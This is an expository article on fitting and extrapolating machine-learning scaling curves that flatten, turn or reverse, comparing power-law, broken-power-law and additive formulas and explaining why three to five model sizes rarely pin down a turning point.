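# Fitting and extrapolating scaling curves that bend, from only a few model sizes

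## Scaling curves and the ways they bend

A scaling curve shows how a machine-learning model's performance changes with its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. To forecast how a larger model will perform, researchers train several small ones, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. The usual formula is a power law, in which multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 described their trends with a power law.

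Some scaling curves do not follow a single power law. They steepen, flatten early, or reverse, so that larger models do worse than smaller ones. A forecaster with only three to five model sizes may have no measurements beyond the point where the curve bends.

### What the axes carry

The horizontal axis shows the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data D (for language models, the number of tokens, or word fragments) or the training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations). For ordinary language models, C is roughly 6 × N × D, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The choice of axis matters when models differ in more than size. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, plot compute because it tracks performance better than parameter count does, but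 they warn that comparisons between series of models that are built differently can still mislead.

The vertical axis shows error, accuracy or loss. Error is the share of answers a model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer or next token. In the formulas here, y is error or loss, so lower is better.

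Researchers usually plot scaling curves with both axes logarithmic, so that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. This fits a thousandfold range of model sizes onto one page. It also turns a power law y = b x^(−c) into a straight line, log y = log b − c log x, which can be extended with a ruler.

Error seldom heads for zero, because real data contain some noise that no model can predict. The power law with a floor allows for this:

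y = a + b x^(−c)

Here a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve and the exponent c sets how fast the curve approaches the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.10 and a model with 100 million parameters has an error of 0.50. If c is about 0.30, the gap above the floor halves with every tenfold increase in size, so models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and a trillion-parameter model has an error of 0.125. The error falls by 40 per cent at the first step but by only 17 per cent at the last. On logarithmic axes the curve therefore flattens steadily, even though a, b and c stay the same.

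A wrong estimate of the floor therefore distorts the rest of the fit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Someone who fitted only the first two models and assumed a floor of zero would estimate an exponent of 0.22 and predict an error of 0.065 at a trillion parameters, about half the true value. The floor also depends on what the developers held fixed. A widely used formula for language models is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where A/N^α is the loss from limited model size, B/D^β is the loss from limited data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If every model in a series trains on the same data, the data term is constant, so it becomes part of the floor in a plot of loss against size.

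### Breaks, inflection points and turning points

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a scaling curve as a series of nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes, joined at breaks where the slope changes sharply or gradually. For example, error might fall by a tenth with each tenfold increase in size, and later by half. This curve has a break even though it improves throughout.

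A turning point is the scale at which a curve stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. Beyond it, the trend from the smaller models points in the wrong direction.

An inflection point is where a curve's curvature changes sign, for example where a falling curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. Whether a curve has one depends on the axes. On ordinary axes, y = 1/(1 + x) is steepest at zero and only flattens from there, so it has no inflection point. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, its values at x = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, which trace an S with an inflection point in the middle. Caballero and colleagues note that some older scaling formulas also have inflection points on logarithmic axes but not on ordinary ones. Stretching either axis moves turning points on the page but cannot create or remove them.

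Researchers have separate names for curves in which performance gets worse as models grow. In inverse scaling, it gets worse over the whole range tested. One task that McKenzie and colleagues describe asks a language model to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it and so fail. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers. In inverted-U scaling, it improves and then declines. An inverse-scaling curve may turn out to be the left half of a U when larger models are tested. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found this on six of eleven tasks when they added a larger model.

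### The same curve in error and in accuracy

These names describe plots of performance, where higher is better. A U-shaped curve becomes a hump if you plot error instead. For example, if accuracy goes from 50 per cent to 35 and then to 60, error goes from 50 per cent to 65 and then to 40.

| Error as models grow | Accuracy as models grow | Name |
|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | ordinary scaling |
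| rises | falls | inverse scaling |
| rises, then falls | falls, then rises | U-shaped scaling |
| falls, then rises | rises, then falls | inverted-U scaling |
| falls, rises, falls | rises, falls, rises | double descent |

The literature does not use consistent names for these curve shapes. Statistics textbooks describe test error as "U-shaped" when a model first improves with added complexity and then gets worse. The language-model scaling literature calls the same pattern an inverted U.

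Plotting accuracy instead of error leaves a curve's turning points at the same scale, but it can move the breaks. On a logarithmic axis, a rise in accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent is a small step, while the matching fall in error, from 10 to 1 per cent, is a tenfold drop. The same results can therefore look nearly flat in one plot and steep in the other.

Loss can change direction with model size where accuracy does not. On a question with two options, a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.45 is wrong, with a loss of 0.80. A larger model that assigns it 0.10 is also wrong, so accuracy is unchanged, but its loss is 2.30, nearly three times as high.

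### Double descent

The best-known curve with two turning points is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the observation to about three decades earlier.

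Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. Well below the threshold, extra parameters capture real structure and the error falls. Close to it, the model can only just fit every training example, noise included, and the fit is badly distorted as a result. Well above it, many solutions fit the data exactly, and training tends to settle on a smoother one that works better on new examples. Belkin and colleagues showed this with a simple network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, where the network was useless as a classifier, and fell steeply beyond that.

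Larger networks can behave the same way. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019) trained image classifiers of increasing width on data in which 15 per cent of the labels had been replaced with wrong ones. Test error peaked at about the width where training error reached zero. They also found peaks without wrong labels, including in translation models, though the effect was generally strongest with wrong labels. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so at some sizes a translation model did worse when trained on 4.5 times as many examples.

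Double descent may not matter much for forecasting a modern language model's loss. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. They suggest that the reason may be regularisation, which is any technique that discourages a model from fitting noise, such as stopping training early. Double descent does show that a curve can reverse twice for reasons that researchers partly understand. The reversals seen in large language models, however, are mostly on particular tasks, and they occur while the overall loss keeps improving.

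### Why there are so few sizes

Fitting a useful curve requires models that differ in scale and little else. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a model family as models that share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. Such families contain few models because the largest ones take so much compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest took about seven times as much compute as the other seven combined. If developers also increase the data in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute.

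Eight model sizes is a lot for a scaling study. Google's original PaLM series had three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues added a 1-billion-parameter model to get a fourth. Academic researchers can train more models by keeping them small. Only 13 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed reported training any model above 2 billion parameters.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, provide more points to fit and help with predicting loss. Choshen and colleagues found that including them greatly improved their fits, and that they could usually estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through its training. But a checkpoint taken halfway generally differs from a model whose whole training was planned around half the data, and current theory does not predict how. Checkpoints of one model also share the same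 N, so the size term A/N^α in the formula above is constant across them, and they cannot be used to estimate α, however many there are. Training time can also produce its own bends, so a bend along one model's training run is poor evidence of a bend across sizes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test error of a single large network fell, rose and fell again during training. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data, it fell and then rose, and in networks too small to fit the data it fell throughout.

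Extra test questions make each measurement more precise, but they add no new points to the scaling curve. McKenzie and colleagues required at least 300 examples per task and recommended about 1,000. For a model that is right half the time, 300 questions leave a standard error of 2.9 percentage points in the measured accuracy, and 1,000 leave 1.6. Extra questions also don't average out the variation between training runs. Models that differ only in their seed, the random starting state, can differ in loss by up to 4 per cent, according to Choshen and colleagues.

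### Testing a forecast on a held-out model

Any formula with enough adjustable constants will pass close to a few points, so a close fit is weak evidence for the formula. A better test is to leave a measured model out of the fit, predict its score and compare. For forecasting, the held-out model should be the largest, since leaving out a middle one only tests whether the formula can predict between measured sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted seven of GPT-3's eight sizes and held out the 175-billion-parameter model, which is more than ten times larger than the next one down.

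They score such predictions by the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE:

RMSLE = √[ (1/n) Σ (log y_i − log ŷ_i)² ]

where y_i is the measured value for held-out point i, ŷ_i is the predicted value and n is the number of held-out points. The logarithm, here the natural one, makes the score depend on ratios, so a prediction of twice the true value counts the same as a prediction of half. If the true errors of two held-out models are 0.20 and 0.15 and the predictions are 0.21 and 0.135, the misses are 5 and 10 per cent and the RMSLE is 0.08. Squaring gives the larger miss more weight. For small values the score reads roughly as a typical percentage miss.

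RMSLE also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error. A forecast of 98 per cent accuracy for a model that reaches 99 per cent has an RMSLE of 0.01. The same forecast expressed as error, 2 per cent against a true 1 per cent, has an RMSLE of 0.69. RMSLEs from two studies are comparable only if both used error or both used accuracy.

### Three ways to be wrong about a bend

A forecast can miss a bend that occurs, predict one that never comes, or predict a real one at the wrong scale. RMSLE alone cannot distinguish these mistakes. For example, three models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters might have errors of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.55, and the forecast is for a held-out model with a trillion. If the curve turns at 200 billion parameters, the held-out error might be 0.45. A forecast that extends the rise indefinitely gives 0.64 and misses the bend. A forecast that puts the turn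 at 5 trillion may also give 0.64, though it has the right shape and only the scale is wrong. If the curve never turns and the held-out error is 0.64, a forecast of a recovery to 0.45 is a false alarm. All three forecasts have an RMSLE of 0.35.

Telling them apart requires looking at the whole predicted curve, and often measuring on both sides of the supposed bend. Even then, calling a bend a false alarm applies only to the measured range. If the largest model anyone has measured has a trillion parameters, a predicted bend at 5 trillion can't be checked yet.

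## Formulas that can represent a bend

A forecast can contain a bend only if its formula allows one. In the standard formulas, error can fall and level off but cannot reverse direction. Representing a reversal requires either a formula with adjustable breaks or the sum of a falling term and a rising one.

### Four formulas that only fall

Caballero and colleagues label the four main older formulas M1 to M4. With x for scale and y for error, they are:

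- M1: y = b x^(−c)
- M2: y = a + b x^(−c)
- M3: y = a + b (1/x + s)^c
- M4: (y − a) / (y₀ − y)^α = b x^(−c)

M1 is a pure power law and M2 is the power law with a floor. M3 comes from research on machine translation. Its constant s makes the curve level off once x is much larger than 1/s, as a floor would, so some papers leave out the floor term a. In M4, y₀ is the error of random guessing, and a larger α keeps the curve near that level for longer. The constants b and c are positive, and s and α are positive or zero.

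At a smooth turning point, the derivative of y passes through zero. The derivative is −bc x^(−c−1) for M1 and M2, and −(bc/x²)(1/x + s)^(c−1) for M3. Both are negative at every scale, so the error always falls as x increases, and none of the three formulas can represent a smooth turning point.

M4 generally has no explicit solution for y, but it does have one for x:

x = [b (y₀ − y)^α / (y − a)]^(1/c)

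Each error between a and y₀ therefore occurs at exactly one scale. A curve with a turning point has the same error at two scales, one on the way down and one on the way up, so M4 cannot have a turning point either.

M4 can, however, have an inflection point on ordinary axes. The second derivatives of M1, M2 and M3 are positive at every scale, which means that these curves are steepest at the start and flatten from there. Caballero and colleagues give an example of M4 that behaves differently. With α = 1, b = 1, c = 2, a floor of 0.25 and a guessing level of 0.75, the formula becomes

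y = 0.25 + 0.5 / (1 + x²)

The error hardly moves at first, falls fastest at x = 0.58 and then flattens towards 0.25.

The exponent in that example is unusually high. When α is 1, the curve has an inflection point on ordinary axes only if c is greater than 1, and Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, note that measured exponents are often far below 1. Curves with exponents that low look S-shaped only when the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

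Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed M4 to handle the stage before a power law sets in, when small models do little better than guessing. They started with a weighted average of the guessing level and the floor, with the weight shifting to the floor as scale grows. They then added α, which gives back M2 when set to zero. They tested both formulas on a simple classifier whose training labels were wrong 20 per cent of the time, which fixes the best achievable error at 0.20. M2 recovered the true curve only when all the points came from the power-law stage, while M4 also worked with earlier points.

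### Joining power laws at breaks

The broken neural scaling law, or BNSL, multiplies a power law by one extra factor for each break:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ fᵢ)

The product runs over the breaks, i = 1 to n. With no breaks, the formula is M2. The constants have these meanings:

- a is the limit that the error approaches if the last segment falls.
- b sets the height of the curve.
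- c₀ sets the slope of the first segment.
- dᵢ is the scale at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in slope at break i.
- fᵢ sets how gradual break i is, with smaller values for sharper breaks.

Astrophysicists already used formulas of this kind, for example to describe a break in the energy spectrum of cosmic-ray electrons.

To see how the formula works, take a single break, subtract the floor and take logarithms:

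log(y − a) = log b − c₀ log x − c₁ f log(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

Well below d, the last logarithm is close to zero, so the curve is a straight line with slope −c₀. Well above d, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and the last term becomes −c₁ log(x/d). The slope there is −(c₀ + c₁). In between, the slope is

−c₀ − c₁w, where w = (x/d)^(1/f) / (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = d. It goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as the scale grows by a factor of 81^f, which is about 2.4 if f is 0.2, 81 if f is 1, and about 6,600 if f is 2. A gradual break can therefore span the whole range of sizes in a study.

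With one break, the error falls and then rises only if c₀ is positive and c₀ + c₁ is negative. If c₁ is negative but c₀ + c₁ is still positive, progress slows down without reversing. If c₀ and c₁ are both positive, the curve gets steeper. At the turning point the slope is zero, so w = −c₀/c₁. Solving for x gives

x* = d × (c₀ / (−c₀ − c₁))^f

The floor does not appear in this expression, because it moves the whole curve up or down without changing where it is level.

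The turning point is at d only if the curve rises after the break exactly as steeply as it fell before. With f = 1, the error is lowest at d/3 if the slope changes from −0.1 to +0.3, and at 3d if it changes from −0.3 to +0.1. With f = 2, these turning points move to d/9 and 9d, so a fitted break at 10 billion parameters could belong to a curve whose error is lowest at 1.1 billion or at 90 billion.

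If c₀ is negative and c₀ + c₁ is positive, the curve rises and then falls, and the same expression gives its peak. Double descent requires two breaks, with slopes that are negative, then positive, then negative.

Some curves begin with a flat stretch where the models do no better than random guessing. For these, Caballero and colleagues set c₀ to zero and b to the error of random guessing minus the floor. If the researcher knows that error, a curve with a single break has four constants to fit instead of six. But the flat stretch counts as its own segment, so an error curve that starts flat, rises and then falls needs two breaks.

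Researchers forecasting accuracy often convert it to error first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a one-break BNSL to 1 minus accuracy because the formula describes a positive quantity that decreases.

### Adding a falling term and a rising term

There is a simpler way to make a curve turn:

y = b x^(−c) + g x^h

All four constants are positive. The first term falls with scale and dominates for small models, and the second rises and dominates for large ones. A floor a can go in front. The derivative is −bc x^(−c−1) + gh x^(h−1), which is zero when

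x^(c+h) = bc / (gh)

Suppose x is the number of parameters in billions, b is 0.3, g is 0.1, and c and h are both 0.3. Models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters then have errors of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.47, and the error is lowest at 6.2 billion parameters.

This sum is a special case of BNSL. Taking out the factor b x^(−c) leaves

y = b x^(−c) × (1 + (g/b) x^(c+h))

which is a one-break BNSL with c₀ = c, c₁ = −(c + h), d = (b/g)^(1/(c+h)) and f = 1/(c + h). In the general formula, f is free. Here the two slopes determine it, which saves one constant.

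The saving restricts the curve's shape, because a sharp turn requires steep slopes on both sides. With c and h both 0.3, f is 1.67, and scale must change by a factor of about 1,500 for w to go from 0.1 to 0.9. A turn this slow is partly visible in advance. In this example, the slope is −0.26 at a hundredth of the turning scale and −0.18 at a tenth of it. But a floor also flattens a curve gradually, so the early flattening is easy to misread.

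A sum of power laws with positive coefficients can flatten or turn upwards on logarithmic axes, but it can never fall more steeply. If all the terms fall, it cannot turn upwards. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a floor plus two falling power laws of training compute and calls the result a broken power law. The faster-falling term matters most at low compute and the slower one at higher compute, and the loss falls throughout.

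For error that rises and then falls, which is U-shaped scaling in accuracy, the sum can go in the denominator:

y = 1 / (b x^(−c) + g x^h)

The error peaks where the sum is smallest, so the expression for the turning point stays the same. With b = 1.54, g = 0.39 and both exponents at 0.3, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have errors of 0.52, 0.65 and 0.52. The formula is unreliable for smaller models. It gives an error of 0.31 at 100 million parameters, where a model would probably be guessing. The formula describes the region around the hump, and it needs another term or another break to represent a flat stretch where models guess.

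### Do real turning points follow the sum?

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that curves which reverse direction always seem to follow the additive pattern rather than the general one-break formula with its free sharpness constant. If this is right, a forecaster who expects a reversal can drop the sharpness constant without making the fit worse.

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that if a model's error has two separate sources, one that shrinks with scale and one that grows, their contributions may add up. The paper's direct evidence for this is narrow. The researchers trained a small network for one pass over a ten-class dataset, varying the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), the spread of the starting weights and the number of steps. Raising the learning rate or the spread too far increases the loss, so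 these curves change direction. They compared two formulas with the same number of fitted constants. The formula with additive opposing terms had an RMSLE of 0.051 on held-out points, compared with 0.081 for the one without them. On the points used for fitting, their errors were almost the same, at 0.035 and 0.038.

That comparison varied neither model size nor the amount of distinct training data. The result makes the additive pattern a reasonable first choice for a turning point in model size, but does not show that the pattern holds there. The paper's evidence for reciprocal formulas concerns upper limits on error, so the hump formula has even less direct support.

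The link between sharpness and slope also fails for some bends that do not reverse. In the sparse parity task, a network sees 40 bits and must work out whether the number of ones among 4 particular bits is odd or even, without knowing which 4 matter. Caballero and colleagues found that this task needed a free f, because the formula fitted and extrapolated poorly over part of the range when they fixed f at 1.

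### Formulas with several inputs

A turning point in model size can move when the amount of data changes, as the peak of double descent does. A formula with size as its only input has to treat each amount of data as a separate curve. The unified neural scaling law, or UNSL, takes several inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, which may include model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Its building block is a BNSL without a floor, in which products of powers replace the single x:

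K = b × ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(−cᵢ₀) × ∏ⱼ (1 + (∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) / dⱼ)^|1/fⱼ|)^(−fⱼ)

Here i runs over the inputs and j over the breaks. Break j occurs where the product of the xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) equals dⱼ, so its position along one input depends on the others. The full formula combines these blocks in three steps:

R = K(several inputs together) + Σₜ K(input t alone)

Q = 1/(1/R + 1/A) + Σₛ 1/(Rₛ + 1/Aₛ)

y = a₀ + 1/( 1/(Q + 1/(Q′ + 1/a₁)) + 1/a₂ )

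Rₛ and Q′ have the same form as R and Q but their own constants. The sum in R represents bottlenecks, such as a dataset that is too small for extra parameters to help. In Q, the first term equals R when R is small and levels off at A when R is large. The terms after it rise because they are reciprocals of falling functions, and they represent the harm from settings such as too high a learning rate.

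In the last line, 1/(Q′ + 1/a₁) represents the harm from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training examples. This term matters when a model trains on the same data more than once. The constant a₀ is the floor, and a₂ is the highest value the measure can take. For a loss with no upper limit, 1/a₂ is zero.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, arrived at a shorter formula that also adds a falling and a rising term, and theirs does vary model size. They write the loss as

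L = E + (L₀ − E) × H/(1 + H), with H = A/N^α + B/T^β + G N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of distinct training examples and T the number of examples seen in training, counting repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and it depends only on the loss type. For a task with ten classes, for example, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. The other eight constants have to be fitted. The three terms of H represent too little capacity, too little training and overfitting.

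If D and T stay fixed, only the first and third terms depend on N, and the loss is lowest where

N^(α+γ) = αA D^δ / (γG)

More distinct data therefore moves the turning point towards larger models. Bryant and Liu found such a minimum when they trained small networks on images of handwritten digits. With all 60,000 training images, it was at around 250,000 parameters.

This is better evidence about model size than the learning-rate experiment. But it still concerns overfitting on limited data, and none of the formula variants that Bryant and Liu tested had a free sharpness. Neither paper tests the additive pattern on the tasks where larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

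The two formulas also treat the top of the curve differently. Bryant and Liu can cap the loss at L₀ because they record each model's lowest validation loss during training, before overfitting has its full effect. Caballero and colleagues give overfitting a separate ceiling, since an overfitted network can do much worse than guessing. On tasks with inverse scaling, the only safe ceiling for error is 100 per cent, because error on a two-option question can climb well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

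### How many constants each formula needs

The table counts the constants that a researcher has to estimate from the data.

| Formula | Constants to fit | Can error change direction? |
|---|---|---|
| M1, power law | 2 | No |
| M2, power law with a floor | 3 | No |
| M3, shifted power law | 4, or 3 without a separate floor | No |
| M4 | 5, or 4 if the guessing level is known | No |
| Two falling power laws and a floor | 5 | No |
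| One falling and one rising power law | 4, or 5 with a floor | Yes, once |
| BNSL with one break | 6 | Yes, once |
| BNSL with two breaks | 9 | Yes, including double descent |

BNSL has three constants, plus three more for each break. Papers write M3 and M4 in different forms. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write M3 without a floor. They fix the guessing level in M4, though they got similar results when they fitted it.

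People who fit the longer formulas often have far more measurements than constants. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, fitted one-break versions of BNSL and UNSL to 47 checkpoints from models with between 22 million and 2 billion parameters. It held out another 33 checkpoints from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even with this much data, the researchers added a small penalty on large constants and ran the fit from several random starting points, because a fitting routine can settle on a poor solution.

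### The objection that BNSL can fit anything

With enough breaks, BNSL can fit any smooth curve of one variable, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* explains that this is because the formula, on logarithmic axes and without its floor, is a small neural network with one hidden unit for each break. A standard theorem shows that such networks can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, given enough units. A close BNSL fit is therefore not evidence that the underlying curve is made of power laws.

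Caballero and colleagues reply that the formula should be judged by how well it extrapolates to held-out points. They find that a few breaks are usually enough.

Even with a simple formula, the closest fit may not give the best forecast. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted M2 to an image classifier's error as its training data grew to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped on those points, and 0.24 fitted best. However, an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion examples.

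However, a successful extrapolation supports the formula only as far as the held-out points reach, and it may be little evidence about the next break. In their own experiment with four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included points from beyond the break.

The test also works only if the number of breaks is chosen without using the held-out points. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few of the remaining points, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. This is hard to do with only five model sizes, because it leaves so few points to fit.

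Penalizing extra constants is a way to compare formulas without setting points aside. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each constant. By this criterion, the best formula was a broken power law for dataset size but a power law with a floor for model size. The small-sample version of the criterion divides by n − k − 1, where n is the number of points and k the number of constants, so using it on a formula with six constants requires at least eight points.

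### Fits that end on a rise

A BNSL curve is a single power law plus a constant beyond its last break. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment collected in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, described the method as roughly finding the last straight segment and projecting it forward. The forecast approaches the constant if that segment falls and grows without limit if it rises.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a double-descent curve in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. When the measurements stop while the error is still rising, BNSL extends the rise indefinitely, but the real error comes back down. The sum of two power laws has the same defect. In the numerical example above, its predicted error passes 100 per cent, an impossible error rate, at about 2 trillion parameters. Adding a ceiling would prevent this, but the curve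 would then level off near the ceiling and not come back down.

Lee and colleagues assume that a rising curve will usually come back down eventually. This assumption fits double descent, but it is less certain for inverse scaling, where Wei and colleagues saw performance recover on only some of the tasks.

A forecaster can allow for a recovery by adding another break to the formula. But if that break is sharp and lies well beyond the largest measured model, it has almost no effect on the fit to the measured points. Very different values of its position and slope then fit equally well, and the predicted recovery depends on the fitting routine's starting values.

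## What three to five points can determine

A one-break BNSL has six constants, but many studies of model size have fewer than six models. Their data can't determine all six constants, so the fitting method determines the rest.

### Fitting a broken power law

Caballero and colleagues fit BNSL in two stages. A grid search first tries every combination of listed values for the constants and keeps the one with the lowest mean squared log error. A nonlinear least-squares routine then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together in small steps until the error stops falling. The starting point matters because the routine only moves toward lower error.

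The worked example in *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid of about 164,000 combinations of starting values. The values for both c₀ and c₁ run from 0 to 0.75, so no starting curve turns upwards. According to the instructions, users may need to change the grid for their own data. Someone looking for an upturn in error should add negative values of c₁, or the least-squares routine will have to reach them from starting values of zero or above.

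Both stages compare log(y + 1) with log(ŷ + 1), where ŷ is the predicted error. Adding 1 keeps the calculation stable when y is close to zero, but it also gives the most weight to models with high error, which are usually the small ones. A 10 per cent miss on an error of 0.50 changes log(y + 1) by 0.033, while the same percentage miss on an error of 0.02 changes it by 0.002. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues add 10^(−16) instead of 1, which makes equal percentage misses count equally. They also penalize large exponents, run the fit from 20 random starting points and keep the result that best fits the data.

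### Choosing the number of breaks

The fitting error is not enough to choose the number of breaks, because adding a break never makes the best possible fit worse. The validation procedure described earlier sets aside the largest few fitting points and keeps the number of breaks that best predicts them. In the newer paper, Caballero and colleagues then put those points back and fit again with the chosen number. They use the same kind of test to decide whether to discard the smallest models, since points from before a sharp early break can be useless for predicting behavior far beyond it.

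If a researcher has only five models and keeps the largest for the final test and the next largest for validation, this procedure leaves three to fit. A power law with a floor has three constants, so three points normally determine it and give one prediction for the validation model. A one-break BNSL has six constants, so infinitely many of its curves pass through the same three points, and some of them also predict the validation model perfectly. The curve the researcher gets depends on the fit's starting values, so a low validation error may be luck. The least-squares routine in the released code will not run when there are fewer points than constants.

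Fitting six constants takes at least eight model sizes, the number GPT-3 had, if one model is kept for validation and another for the final test. The sum of a falling and a rising power law has four constants, so it needs at least six sizes with the same two models held out. These minimums leave no spare points to average out noise.

In one example, Caballero and colleagues accurately extrapolate a model's score on a reading-comprehension test as its maximum input length grows. They had measurements at only four lengths and held out at least one, so they fitted the curve to at most three points. Three points cannot determine six constants, so the accurate forecast is not evidence that the data were enough to locate a break.

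### Two curves through the same three points

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that three models with relative sizes 1, 10 and 100 have errors of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.375. Both of these formulas fit all three, apart from rounding in the exponents:

- Levelling curve: y = 0.30 + 0.30 x^(−0.301)
- Turning curve: y = 0.54 x^(−0.176) + 0.06 x^(0.176)

| Relative size | Levelling curve | Turning curve |
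|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 10,000 | 0.319 | 0.410 |

The levelling curve keeps falling towards 0.30. The turning curve reaches its lowest error, 0.36, at a relative size of about 512 and then rises.

Three points give only two slopes on logarithmic axes, and so one change of slope. Here the slope goes from −0.125 to −0.079. Either a floor or a rising term that is starting to matter can produce that change. Without a second change of slope, the data cannot distinguish between them.

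A fourth model, at a relative size of 1,000, would not help much, because the two predictions differ by 0.025 and a test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.021. Making the difference three times the standard error would take about 3,300 questions, even before accounting for variation between seeds and errors in the first three measurements. A fifth model, at 10,000, would separate the curves even with 500 questions, because the predictions differ by 0.092 at that size. But that model is about 20 times the size at the turning point, so the researchers would have measured the bend instead of forecasting it.

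### How small errors become large ones

The levelling curve is a special case of the sum of two power laws. When h is zero, the term g x^h is the constant g, which acts as a floor. The curve therefore turns only if h is above zero, and four points are enough to calculate h. The next table keeps the first three invented errors and varies the fourth.

| Measured error at 1,000 | Fitted h | Shape of the fitted curve | Forecast at 10,000 |
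|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3275 | −0.046 | falls towards zero | 0.291 |
| 0.3375 | 0 | levels off at 0.30 | 0.319 |
| 0.3475 | 0.067 | turns at about 2,200 | 0.351 |
| 0.3625 | 0.176 | turns at about 512 | 0.410 |

A change of 0.01 in one measurement, about half its standard error, decides whether the forecast contains a turning point.

Mathematicians have long known this problem as fitting a sum of exponentials, since x^(−c) equals e^(−c ln x) and a sum of power laws in x is therefore a sum of exponentials in ln x. Kaufmann's *Fitting a Sum of Exponentials to Numerical Data* notes that the fit is usually straightforward if the rates are known but ill-conditioned if they are not, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) applies this to scaling curves. Over a narrow range of sizes, power laws with similar exponents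 have almost the same shape, so the fit can increase one and decrease another with little change to the curve, and noise causes large extrapolation errors.

Kaufmann's distinction suggests one way to fit the curve with so few points. The exponents of the power laws, c and h, correspond to the rates in a sum of exponentials. If a researcher knew c and h from another source, only b and g would remain, and three models would determine them with one point to spare.

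Zhao and Ren cancel the floor by taking differences between the errors of successive models. In the example, the differences are 0.15 and 0.075, and their ratio gives the levelling curve's exponent. Zhao and Ren use this kind of calculation to start the full fit. Their methods missed by an average of 5.89 per cent on held-out models from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. However, differencing does not cancel a rising term or remove noise. Changing the third error in the example from 0.375 to 0.385 would raise the estimated floor from 0.30 to 0.34, and changing it to 0.365 would lower the estimate to 0.25.

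The choice of formula can matter as much as the noise. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six Pythia models with and without a floor, and the two exponents differ by nearly a factor of two.

More data does not always remove the ambiguity, even when no bend is involved. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied the standard formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β on four published sets of training runs. The usual method runs a least-squares-like search from a grid of starting points and reports the best result. They looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest training compute. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

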